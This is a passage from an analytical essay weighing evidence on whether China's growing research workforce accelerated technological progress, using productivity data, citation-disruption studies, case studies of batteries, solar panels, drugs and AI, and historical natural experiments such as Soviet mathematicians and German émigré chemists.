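A fairer calculation compares the two scenarios year by year. In one, China's research workforce grows steadily from 354,000 in 1991 to 2.64 million in 2022, while in the other it stays at 354,000. In both, the rest of the world adds researchers at the same steady pace, β is 3 and there is no duplication. By 2022, technology is only 2.4% more advanced with the expansion than without it, an average of 0.08 percentage points of extra growth a year. The extra growth reaches 0.15 points in 2022. Technology is eventually about 8% more advanced, so about two thirds of the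 benefit comes after 2022.

The effect on official statistics would be even smaller. Jones measures technology in units that make an improvement look about 1.5 times as large as it does in ordinary TFP, so an 8% gain in his units would appear as a little over 5% in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

### Why the productivity figures can't settle it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the years since 1990 into four periods, in which American TFP growth averaged 0.9%, 1.3%, 0.6% and 1.0% a year. The standard deviation of these averages is about 0.3 percentage points, which is as large as the highest estimate of China's effect at Jones's preferred γ and almost four times the year-by-year estimate.

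With that much variation, an economist would need about 16 such periods before a lasting rise of 0.29 points and another 16 after it, or roughly 140 years on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only four periods, but no reasonable correction would bring it down to the three decades available.

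Economists have had trouble detecting much larger changes. Fernald and colleagues found that TFP growth fell dramatically in Britain, France and Germany after 2007, but their tests for a change in trend at an unknown date rarely found a statistically significant break around that time. Similar tests did find breaks in the United States in 1973, 1995 and 2006, but those changes were several times larger than any the model predicts from China's researchers.

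Economists also recognise such changes late. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. Using only data up to 1997, the model still gave an uncertain result, although the computer boom had already begun and turned out to raise TFP growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Policymakers in 1997 had even less reliable evidence, because statisticians had not yet revised the preliminary data.

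The same model gave a 57% probability of fast growth in late 2025 using output per hour, and 21% using TFP. Even if fast growth has begun, AI investment is a more obvious cause than the hiring of Chinese researchers, because that hiring has gone on for thirty years.

A temporary rise in productivity can also be mistaken for a lasting one. Output per hour jumped in the United States, Britain and the euro area in 2020, and some commentators thought the pandemic had permanently raised productivity by forcing companies to work digitally. By 2022 output per hour was back near its earlier trend. Quarterly figures vary even more. American TFP grew at an annual rate of 3.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at an annual rate of 0.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

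Economists disagree about whether TFP growth in Europe rose or fell after 1995. In Bergeaud's figures, it fell by almost half in the euro area. Fernald and colleagues find that it rose in Germany and France between 1995 and 2007. They leave out government, health, education and real estate, and they treat Italy and Spain separately, which may explain much of the difference. They also warn that different editions of the European data give different results for these years.

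The model's success in predicting about 1% growth is not independent evidence either, because Jones bases his γ of one third on the same history. New ideas added about 1% a year to American incomes while research effort grew by about 3% a year, and γ is the ratio of the two. Putting 3% back into the model therefore has to produce 1%. The same history also fits Cowen's view that progress depends mainly on a few exceptional people and institutions.

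Jones acknowledges this problem. He has two unknowns, γ and the true growth of research effort, but only one fact to estimate them from, the growth that came from ideas. He suspects that the usual counts miss some research, such as the work of starting a new company, and he is unsure how much foreign research to include. If true research effort had grown by only 1% a year, the same growth from ideas would imply a γ of 1. The gain from China's researchers could then be about 30% instead of 9%, provided they made up the same share of true research effort.

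The productivity figures therefore can't show whether the researchers China added made technology 8%, 2% or 0% more advanced in the long run.

### Jones's forecast for China and India

Jones expects the larger effects to come later. In his 2021 paper, he imagines the world's research workforce growing threefold or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With γ at one third, this would eventually raise income per person by 44% or 91%. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

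These are very large expansions. South Korea has the highest density of researchers of the countries compared earlier, at 91 per 10,000 people. If China and India both reached that density and no other country changed, the world would have about 34 million researchers, three times as many as in 2022. If every country reached it, the total would be 6.4 times the 2022 number. Reaching Jones's upper figure would therefore require a worldwide density slightly above South Korea's.

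The forecast also assumes that the new researchers will be as productive at the frontier as the existing ones. Jones has some grounds for optimism about China, citing figures that show Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more of the most highly cited papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2013–2016 than any other university. But the average could still be low even with one excellent university, and citations between Chinese scientists inflate such figures.

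The gain Jones forecasts is small compared with the sources of growth that he says cannot last. He estimates that the rising research share and rising education together supplied 1.2 points of past American growth, and neither can continue forever. An extra 0.2 to 0.4 points would replace between a sixth and a third of that. In his framework, finding many more researchers in China and India may mostly keep growth from slowing, so observers would again see no acceleration.

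### Whether papers and patents became less disruptive

Productivity is an indirect measure of scientific progress, since a discovery may take decades to affect the economy, or may never affect it. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure progress directly from citations. The best-known attempt is by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who argued in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive.

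Park and colleagues used a score called the CD index, which measures whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Suppose a paper on a new method cites ten older papers. Each later paper that cites the new paper but none of the ten counts as +1, because the new paper has apparently made them obsolete. Each later paper that cites both the new paper and any of the ten counts as −1, and each that cites only the older work counts as zero. The score is the average of these values over the first five years after publication, so it runs from −1 to 1. They found that the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science between 1945 and 2010, and that patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

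This result would fit the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but missing data can inflate the score. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so every citation to the paper counts as +1 and it gets the highest possible score. Old records with missing references would therefore make past science look more disruptive than it was.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) checked a random sample of works that had the top disruptiveness score and no references listed in the database. In the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references to earlier work. When such works were excluded, the measured decline in disruptiveness disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

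Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline is real. Their regression still shows a statistically significant decline after controlling for works with no listed references. But it also supports part of the criticism, because a paper with no listed references scores 0.69 points higher than other papers, while the average paper in 1969 scores only 0.013 points lower than one in 1945. With so many papers in the data, even a tiny change is statistically significant, so the decline over those years could be real but unimportant.

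The missing references probably explain much of the original result for papers, but they explain less of it for patents, where the critics themselves still found some decline.

Even a real decline would be weak evidence about the recent expansion of research. The original study ends in 2010, and China has added more than half of its current researchers since then. The score is also an average, so it falls if scientists write many more ordinary papers while the number of disruptive ones stays the same. Park and colleagues found roughly that pattern, with a nearly constant number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year. If that count is correct, the added researchers did not produce more breakthroughs in total. But a work with missing references automatically gets the top score, so errors in the records distort the count of highly disruptive works the most.

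## Batteries, solar cells, medicines and AI: technologies where China added many researchers

World averages could hide large gains in the fields where China's new researchers were concentrated. Batteries, solar cells, medicines and AI are good tests because China went from a minor to a leading contributor in each within about two decades. Progress in most of these fields can also be measured without citations, for example by the price of a battery or the number of new drugs approved. If adding researchers speeds up discovery, progress should have been faster after the Chinese researchers joined these fields than before.

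The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks research in 74 technologies. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts China's share of papers in these technologies at 13% in 2005 and nearly 40% today. ASPI also counts the papers in each technology that are among the 10% most cited. This measure somewhat favours China because Chinese authors cite each other heavily.

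### Batteries

China's rise was steepest in batteries. Its share of highly cited research rose from 10% in 2003 to 75% in 2023, while the American share fell from 30% to 5%, according to ASPI. The United States kept pace until about 2012, so most of the change came in the following decade.

Battery prices were already falling fast by then. The table compares a price series for small cylindrical cells, like those used in laptops, with one for complete battery packs, which combine many cells with a casing and electronics.

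| | Price per kilowatt-hour at the start | Price per kilowatt-hour at the end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylindrical cells | $2,140 (average for 1995–2000) | $260 (average for 2010–2015) | 13% |
| Complete packs | $1,474 (2010) | $108 (2025) | 16% |

The second row overstates progress in the later period because manufacturers built few packs for electric cars in 2010, and those packs cost several times as much per kilowatt-hour as a laptop cell. Comparing the $260 cell with the $108 pack gives a fall of only about 8% a year after inflation, but this understates the fall in cell prices because a pack includes more than its cells. Cell prices have probably fallen between 8% and 16% a year since the early 2010s, so they give no clear sign that progress sped up.

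Research is only one reason batteries became cheaper. Larger factories also spread their fixed costs over more cells, and workers get better at a process by repeating it, which economists call learning by doing. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, tried to separate these causes. They wrote an equation for the cost of a cell based on its materials, prices, design and factory size, then calculated how much changes in each contributed to the fall in cost.

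Dividing the credit is hard because the effects of the changes multiply. Suppose a cell costs $8, and then its materials halve in price and its capacity doubles, so the same amount of energy storage costs $2. Counting the cheaper materials first credits them with $4 of the $6 saved and the higher capacity with $2, while counting the capacity first reverses those amounts. Ziegler and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which credit each change with $3 in this example.

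They estimate that a typical cell cost $810 per kilowatt-hour to make in the late 1990s and $210 in the early 2010s. They attribute 54% of the fall to research, 30% to scale, 2% to learning by doing and 14% to other causes. More than 90% of research's contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Over the same period, the capacity of a standard-size cell rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, or about 4% a year.

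These shares depend on some judgement calls. For example, nobody knows exactly why electrode materials became cheaper, so Ziegler and colleagues split that saving equally between research, scale and other causes. Research still had the largest share in nearly every alternative they tried. They also count work on pilot production lines as research, which partly explains why the share for learning by doing is so small.

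This is good evidence that battery research lowers costs, but most of that research took place outside China. Japanese companies made many of the early cells, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that Japan and South Korea once led the industry. The data end in 2015, too early for China's surge in battery research after 2013 to have had much effect on costs.

More recent price falls seem to have different causes. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 8% drop in 2025 to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper electrode material. Packs cost less in China, at $84 per kilowatt-hour, and BloombergNEF analyst Colin McKerracher attributes this to the same three factors and lower input costs. China has about 80% of the world's battery manufacturing capacity, according to REN21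 (2026), an international renewable energy network.

Price cuts caused by excess capacity aren't technological progress, and they can reverse when weaker companies close. Researchers at the University of Texas described the new electrode material in the 1990s. It stores less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based materials it replaces, and Chinese engineers did a great deal of work to make it good enough for ordinary cars. That work made batteries much cheaper but did little to raise their maximum energy density.

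### Solar cells

In the early 2000s, the United States led in both highly cited solar research and solar panel manufacturing, followed by Japan and Germany. China then overtook all three in both. ASPI calls the match between research and manufacturing remarkable, but the match doesn't show which caused the other, because a country with a large solar industry also has more reason to hire solar researchers.

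Three of the causes economists usually give for falling costs appear here too. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) applied the same method to solar panels. In 2015 prices, panels cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The shares in the table are sums of the contributions the paper lists for each period.

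| | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per watt, per year | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Rise in panel efficiency, percentage points per year | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Share of the cost fall due to research | 61% | 43% |
| Share due to scale | 19% | 47% |
| Share due to learning by doing | 7% | 7% |
| Share due to other causes | 13% | 4% |

Solar panel costs fell faster after 2001, but efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity, rose slightly more slowly. The typical factory grew 75-fold, from about 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Kavlak and colleagues say scale approached research in importance after 2001, but in their list of contributions it ranks slightly higher.

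Multiplying these shares by the rate at which costs fell gives a rough measure of how fast research lowered costs. Research lowered the cost of solar panels by between 5 and 6% a year in both periods. The contribution of scale rose from about 2% a year to nearly 6%, which is enough to explain why costs fell faster in the second period.

Up to 23% of the reduction in solar costs between 1980 and 2012 shouldn't be credited to solar researchers, because it came from outside the solar industry, mainly from chip manufacturing, where companies had already learned to grow and slice silicon crystals.

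The gains in solar panel efficiency after 2012 are more favorable to China. The typical panel converted 15.2% of sunlight in 2012 and converts about 22% today. That rise of more than half a percentage point a year is over twice the earlier pace, and it came when China had more solar researchers than ever. Of the physical measures available for batteries and solar cells, panel efficiency shows the clearest acceleration.

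But most of it came from ordinary panels catching up with what laboratories could already do. Australian researchers had made silicon cells with an efficiency of about 25% by 2000. When the Chinese company LONGi took the record from Kaneka of Japan in 2022, it did so with an efficiency of only 26.8%. One of the main designs behind the better panels also came from Australia, in the 1980s, and spread widely only after Chinese manufacturers found ways to produce it cheaply. Silicon cells have a theoretical limit of about 29%, so nobody could have raised the record very far. Progress has been faster in cells that add a layer of perovskite to the silicon, and LONGi has set records with those too.

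### Medicines

China caught up later in medicine. American institutions published more than half of the highly cited papers on genetic engineering every year until 2010. By 2022 China and the United States each published 30%. China is ahead in ASPI's latest five-year count, which covers 2021–2025. The United States still led in vaccines in ASPI's 2024 report.

The number of drug candidates, meaning compounds that companies are testing or preparing to test, rose much faster. Chinese companies had a few per cent of the world's candidates in 2015 and roughly a quarter by the mid-2020s.

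Western companies now pay large sums for some Chinese drugs, which is better evidence of quality than the number of drugs developed. In 2022, the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay $500 million upfront for rights to ivonescimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso. In a later trial in China, lung cancer patients who took it went a median of 11.1 months before their disease worsened, compared with 5.8 months for patients on Keytruda, the standard treatment. Ivonescimab blocks two proteins that help tumours survive. Scientists outside China had discovered both proteins, and approved drugs already targeted each one, but blocking both with a single molecule was new and apparently useful.

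New drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration have also risen, from an average of about 24 a year in 2000–2009 to 46 a year in 2015–2024. China's researchers can't have caused much of this increase, because it was well under way by 2014, and the first cancer drug discovered in China to win American approval, zanubrutinib, did so only in 2019. A drug usually takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval.

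The real test is therefore still to come. If Chinese companies have a quarter of all drug candidates, and other companies have as many as they would have had without China, the world total is a third higher as a result. If Chinese candidates also succeed as often as others, American approvals should eventually rise by about a third, from 46 a year to around 62.

There are good reasons to expect less. Many Chinese companies work on the same few targets, so several candidates may yield only one useful drug, which is the duplication that λ measures in Jones's model. Companies will never seek American approval for some Chinese drugs. Approvals are also a crude measure, since a minor variation on an existing drug counts as much as the first treatment for a disease.

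### AI

In AI, China had as many researchers as the United States before it had comparable results. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) counted 105,103 people in China and 94,363 in the United States who had at least three papers, most of them on AI, between 2000 and 2021. The United States produced 43.9% of the papers among the 1% most cited each year, and China 10.9%.

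Those figures imply about four and a half times as many top papers per American scientist as per Chinese scientist. The gap exists partly because China's workforce grew quickly in the last five years of the data, and its new members had little time to publish. China's share of top papers was also rising. The method assigns each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, so a paper by Chinese doctoral students in California counts as American.

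Conference data are more recent and show separately where researchers come from and where they work. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes two samples of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
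| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The share of authors from China and the share working there rose by similar amounts. Assuming nearly everyone at a Chinese institution came from China, Chinese researchers working abroad made up about 18% of all authors in 2019 and about 20% in 2022. Most of the growth in Chinese talent therefore went to Chinese institutions.

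American laboratories still depend heavily on people from China. In the 2019 sample, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, and 31% had one from the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 of these Chinese researchers six years later and found 87 still at American institutions, about half of them in companies. Ten had moved to China, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Comparing the two countries therefore understates what China's expansion of education did for AI, because much of that contribution is counted as American.

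ASPI gives machine learning its highest rating for the risk of a Chinese monopoly because China publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as any other country and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. Yet the most capable models are still American, and the best open Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, trail them by some months. Leading companies publish little of their best work, and American restrictions limit China's access to advanced chips. Even allowing for both, a lead in highly cited papers does not necessarily mean a lead in the technology.

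China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% between the top US and Chinese models, the smallest on record. This figure is hard to interpret because a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in errors. If one model answers 95% of test questions correctly and another 92%, the second makes 60% more mistakes. Gaining a few points on a test can also take many months of work.

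A larger dispute concerns how China got so close. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. One team in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's models to write training material in other languages for their own smaller models.

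An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a way to measure how much distillation contributed.

Distillation is almost pure catch-up research, because it trains a model to do what another model can already do. If it explains most of China's progress, the small gap is weak evidence that Chinese researchers have advanced the frontier. The Shanghai team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires computing power. Chinese companies have stayed close with fewer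 advanced chips, which suggests that their researchers also found ways to use those chips better.

Ideas and models also move from China to America. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups build products on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen models because they perform well for their cost. This is stronger evidence than a citation that foreigners use Chinese research, because a startup risks its own product on the model it chooses. But it mostly shows that China supplies good models cheaply, and is little evidence of who first discovered the methods behind them.

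### Were the returns large?

These fields provide the best available evidence that adding researchers is worthwhile. The price of a battery pack fell by 93% between 2010 and 2025, while China became the centre of both research and production. The efficiency of ordinary solar panels rose more than twice as fast as before. Chinese companies now invent drugs that Western companies pay hundreds of millions of dollars for, and they have built AI models close to the best in the world. If the extra researchers contributed almost nothing, other causes must explain all of this progress.

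One reply is that China chose fields that were already moving fast. Battery prices fell by 13% a year when Japan led the industry, and research was lowering the cost of solar panels by 5 to 6% a year before China had many solar researchers. Fast-moving fields attract researchers, so finding more researchers in them doesn't show that the researchers caused the fast progress.

The choice of field also matters a great deal in Jones's model. With his β of 0.2 for computer chips and no duplication of research, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes the technology 32 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, compared with a gain of 26% for the American economy as a whole. If batteries and solar cells are closer to chips than to the whole economy, high returns in those fields don't show what a country would gain by adding researchers in every field. The gains would still be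 real, and a government that steers its researchers towards such fields uses them well.

The other common reply is that China's main achievement was making existing products cheaply. The evidence on solar panels before 2012 strongly supports this, and what is known about recent battery prices also supports it. But research and manufacturing are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Engineers had to design the machines for factories 75 times as large, and the OECD's definition of research includes developing new production processes. Some of the savings that Kavlak and colleagues attribute to scale probably required research too.

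Higher sales also lead to more research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. The figure combines the effects of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that private companies did that half in response to demand. If private research contributed nothing, the policies would still account for about a third. Some of the researchers China's solar companies hired were therefore a result of the industry's growth rather than its original cause.

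Research clearly made batteries and solar panels better and cheaper, but its effect is best documented for the years before China dominated that research. Later gains came more from scale, competition and the skilled use of older discoveries. In medicines, the results are mostly still in trials, and in AI, nobody has separated original progress from distillation. The evidence is consistent with China's added researchers having made a useful contribution, but it doesn't show that frontier discovery sped up in proportion to their number.

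Large gains in a few technologies would also be hard to detect in the productivity of a whole economy. An industry that makes up 1% of an economy and cuts its costs by 15% a year adds only about 0.15 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

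## Sudden changes in researcher numbers that allow a cleaner test

Economists learn more about the effect of adding researchers from sudden changes in their numbers with an outside cause than from growth in fields such as batteries, which were already advancing quickly. A government plan or the collapse of a state, for example, can affect some fields much more than others, and the less affected fields then serve as a comparison group.

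The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a country's chemists publish 100 papers a year before a change and 180 after it, while its mathematicians, whom the change did not affect, go from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is 80 minus 30, or 50 papers a year. This estimate is right only if the chemists' output would otherwise have grown as much as the mathematicians' did.

The two best-known studies of this kind had different results. The number of American mathematics papers hardly changed when several hundred Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States in the 1990s. But after 26 chemistry professors fled there from Nazi Germany and Austria, American patenting in their fields rose by about a third. The results differ mainly because only the chemists' field could expand.

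### When posts and journal space are limited

In January 2006 the Chinese government adopted a long-term plan to make the country a scientific superpower by 2050, and research spending almost doubled by 2010. In the European Central Bank working paper *The rise of China in academic research*, Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov compared the four sciences that the plan targeted with mathematics and economics, which received less attention. They used 327,628 articles from 40 leading journals between 2000 and 2022, and divided the credit for each article among its authors' countries.

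| Field | Targeted by the plan | China's share, 2000–2005 | China's share, 2017–2022 | US share, 2000–2005 | US share, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Yes | 2.4% | 36.4% | 45.8% | 20.8% |
| Physics | Yes | 2.1% | 23.5% | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Biology | Yes | 0.8% | 11.9% | 51.8% | 42.3% |
| Medicine | Yes | 0.3% | 4.4% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | No | 1.2% | 5.3% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
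| Economics | No | 0.2% | 1.8% | 76.3% | 63.9% |

Cozariuc and colleagues estimate that the plan raised China's output in the targeted fields by 26% on average after 2006, and by 85% in 2022. Before the plan, China and other countries showed no significant difference in trend between the two groups of fields.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because China's share rose about as much in medicine, which the plan targeted (4.1 percentage points), as in mathematics, which it did not (4.2 points). Chemistry and physics account for most of the contrast, and the physics group includes two journals in materials science, where China is especially strong.

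The 26% also doesn't measure growth in the number of papers, because Cozariuc and colleagues added 1 to each country's papers per million people before taking logarithms, to keep countries with no papers in the data. By 2017–2022 China published only about 20 articles a year in the mathematics journals, or 0.015 per million people. Doubling that number would count as a rise of only 1.5%, so the method understates growth in small fields. The main result held under other methods that avoid this problem, so its direction is more reliable than the percentage.

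It is also unclear how much of the difference the plan caused. Mathematicians and economists need few laboratories, so any increase in money for equipment would have favoured the targeted fields even without the plan. The plan also listed some applications of mathematics among its priorities, which makes mathematics an imperfect comparison.

Even if the plan caused all of the increase, the targeted fields may have gained few discoveries. Cozariuc and colleagues conclude that China's rise in publications came mostly at the expense of the United States, whose share of the chemistry articles fell by 25 percentage points. If a leading journal prints the same number of articles as before, each additional Chinese article displaces one from another country. The displaced article probably appears in a less prestigious journal, so its result is not lost, and the editors presumably preferred the article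 that replaced it. But shares of a fixed set of journals would be the same whether or not chemistry as a whole had sped up. Ku and Mu's finding that chemistry departments abroad did better where Chinese research surged is stronger evidence of a real gain.

The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians lets economists study displacement more closely by following the people who faced the new competition. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran did this with publication records.

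Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades. They needed special permission to publish abroad, and the authorities opened their letters. As a result, they had specialised in different fields from Americans. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992 more than 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. They had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians.

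An American who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new rivals and ideas, while a statistician faced few of either. Borjas and Doran measured how closely the earlier work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched Soviet specialities. They estimate that someone whose work matched completely published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than someone whose work was unrelated. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in that time. Few mathematicians had close to a complete match, so the typical loss was much smaller.

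Jobs were scarce because universities created few new ones. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–1991 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 leading departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Americans in Soviet-style fields became more likely to move, often to universities that produced less research, and some left academic mathematics altogether.

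To find the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers the existing American mathematicians would have written if no Soviet mathematicians had arrived. They made one prediction for 1992–1999 by extending each group's earlier publishing record, and another for 1992–2008 by removing the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet research.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
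|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Written by existing American mathematicians | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total. This is accurate, but it doesn't show that they added nothing. On the longer-run estimate, the total rose by 284 papers a year while the émigrés wrote 432, so about two thirds of their papers were a net addition. If papers measured ideas, λ, the duplication parameter in Jones's model, would also be about two thirds. But the margin of error is very wide, ranging from a slight loss to a gain larger than everything the émigrés wrote.

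These totals leave out mathematicians who began publishing after 1989, including the émigrés' students. Borjas and Doran examined students separately and found that those with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But students of American advisers in Soviet-style fields published less than before, and because there were many more of them, the net effect seems to have been negative.

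A count of papers can also fail to measure the knowledge that newcomers brought. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. If American mathematicians solved better problems without publishing more papers, the totals in the table would not change, but citations would probably rise. Citations were 4% higher than predicted, but that difference is not significant either.

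Borjas and Doran also compared countries, because some received many émigrés and others almost none. Israel gained 122, or 12% of its existing mathematicians, while Japan gained 7. Mathematicians in Soviet-style fields lost more in countries that received more émigrés, and also in countries that published more in international journals. So competition for jobs and for journal space both seem to have mattered, although the clearest version of this comparison has only ten countries.

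### When a field can expand

Chemistry in the 1930s had fewer such limits. An inventor does not need a university post to apply for a patent, and the patent office does not reject one invention to make room for another.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. By 1941 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studied how American inventors responded to their arrival. It used 1.37 million American patents from 1920 to 1970, which the patent office sorts into classes by technology. The émigrés had patents in 60 classes, and another 106 classes contained patents by other German-speaking chemists but none by the émigrés.

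| American patents per class and year, without the émigrés' own | 1920–1932 | 1933–1970 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 | 138 |
| Classes with patents by other German-speaking chemists only | 218 | 249 | 30 |

Moser and colleagues estimate an effect of 75 patents per class per year, or 31%, after controlling for the age of each field, patenting by foreigners, and agreements between companies to pool their patents.

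This increase came from new inventors rather than those already active. The émigrés' arrival brought an estimated 58 additional American inventors a year into each of their fields, and about three quarters of these had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Already active inventors who worked mostly in the émigrés' fields were, if anything, slightly less likely to patent after 1933.

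The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, including those who never went to America. These chemists could not have picked their fields with later American conditions in mind. The estimated effect rose from 31% to 71%. One possible reason is that American anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the prominent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he looked too Jewish.

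Both estimates are too large to take literally. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes over 38 years comes to 171,000. The average patent appears in about 1.5 classes, so this is roughly 110,000 different patents, or more than 4,000 for each of the 26 professors. The professors received only 157. Moser and colleagues argue that the professors' fields also reflect a wider movement of scientists, and identified 34 younger chemists who also emigrated to the United States. Dividing the patents among all 60 people still gives about 1,900 each.

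The émigrés' fields were probably growing for other reasons too. These fields were on average about four years younger than the comparison fields, and young fields often grow faster. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each field's earlier trend, the estimates became much less precise, and those based on the dismissed chemists' fields fell. The finding that newcomers rather than established inventors produced the growth is more convincing than the estimated size of the effect, because it depends on who the inventors were.

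Chinese companies could also make use of more educated workers. The government sharply expanded university admissions in the late 1990s, and the number of graduates entering the workforce surged from 2003. Industries that depend heavily on educated workers stood to gain more than others. Che and Zhang (2018), in *Human Capital, Technology Adoption and Firm Performance*, found that total factor productivity in these industries accelerated after 2003 relative to other industries.

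The same industries also began adopting new technology faster, partly by importing it, and most graduates do not become researchers. The university expansion is therefore good evidence that educated workers help a country catch up, but it provides little evidence about whether adding researchers advances the technological frontier.

Gu and Jia (2025), in *Rising Skill Supply, Technological Changes, and Innovation*, model how companies divide skilled workers between production and research. In their model, total factor productivity rose by 12% between 2004 and 2018, or about 0.8% a year. This is the combined effect of a larger supply of skilled workers, technological change that favoured skilled workers, and technological change that favoured research, so it can't be attributed to the additional graduates alone.

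### Who the added researchers are

The Soviet mathematicians and the German chemists were among the best in their fields, and an average newcomer would presumably have had a smaller effect. Talent is hard to measure separately from success, because most of the usual measures, such as papers and prizes, require a research career.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) avoided this problem by starting with teenagers. It followed all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was between 1981 and 2000. Everyone in a given year faces the same six problems, so researchers can use the scores to compare talent between countries. The scores also predict later success. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten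 leading departments.

Participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score, or about a third fewer citations per paper. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that without such losses the whole group could have published 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. The group published a little over 15,000 papers, so the loss is around 1,500 papers.

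These figures cover only mathematics, so a participant who became an engineer or an economist counts as a loss, even if they made important discoveries. But Agarwal and Gaule regard their estimate as a lower bound on the loss from growing up in a poor country, because anyone who reached the Olympiad had already overcome many of the obstacles that poor children face. The estimate leaves out equally gifted children who never had a mathematics teacher good enough to notice them.

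The result partly supports both Cowen and Jones. A small number of people are far more likely than others to make major advances, as Cowen argues. But many of them live in countries with few research posts, and one way to reach them is to expand education and research there. A country that does so will also hire many less gifted researchers, so the average ability of its researchers may fall even as more of the world's most gifted people enter research.

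The 10% gain also assumes that the missing mathematicians would not displace anyone. If the number of university posts stayed fixed, an Olympiad medallist from a poor country would take a post that someone else would have held. Mathematics would gain only the difference between what the two people could do, though that could still be large if the medallist were much better.

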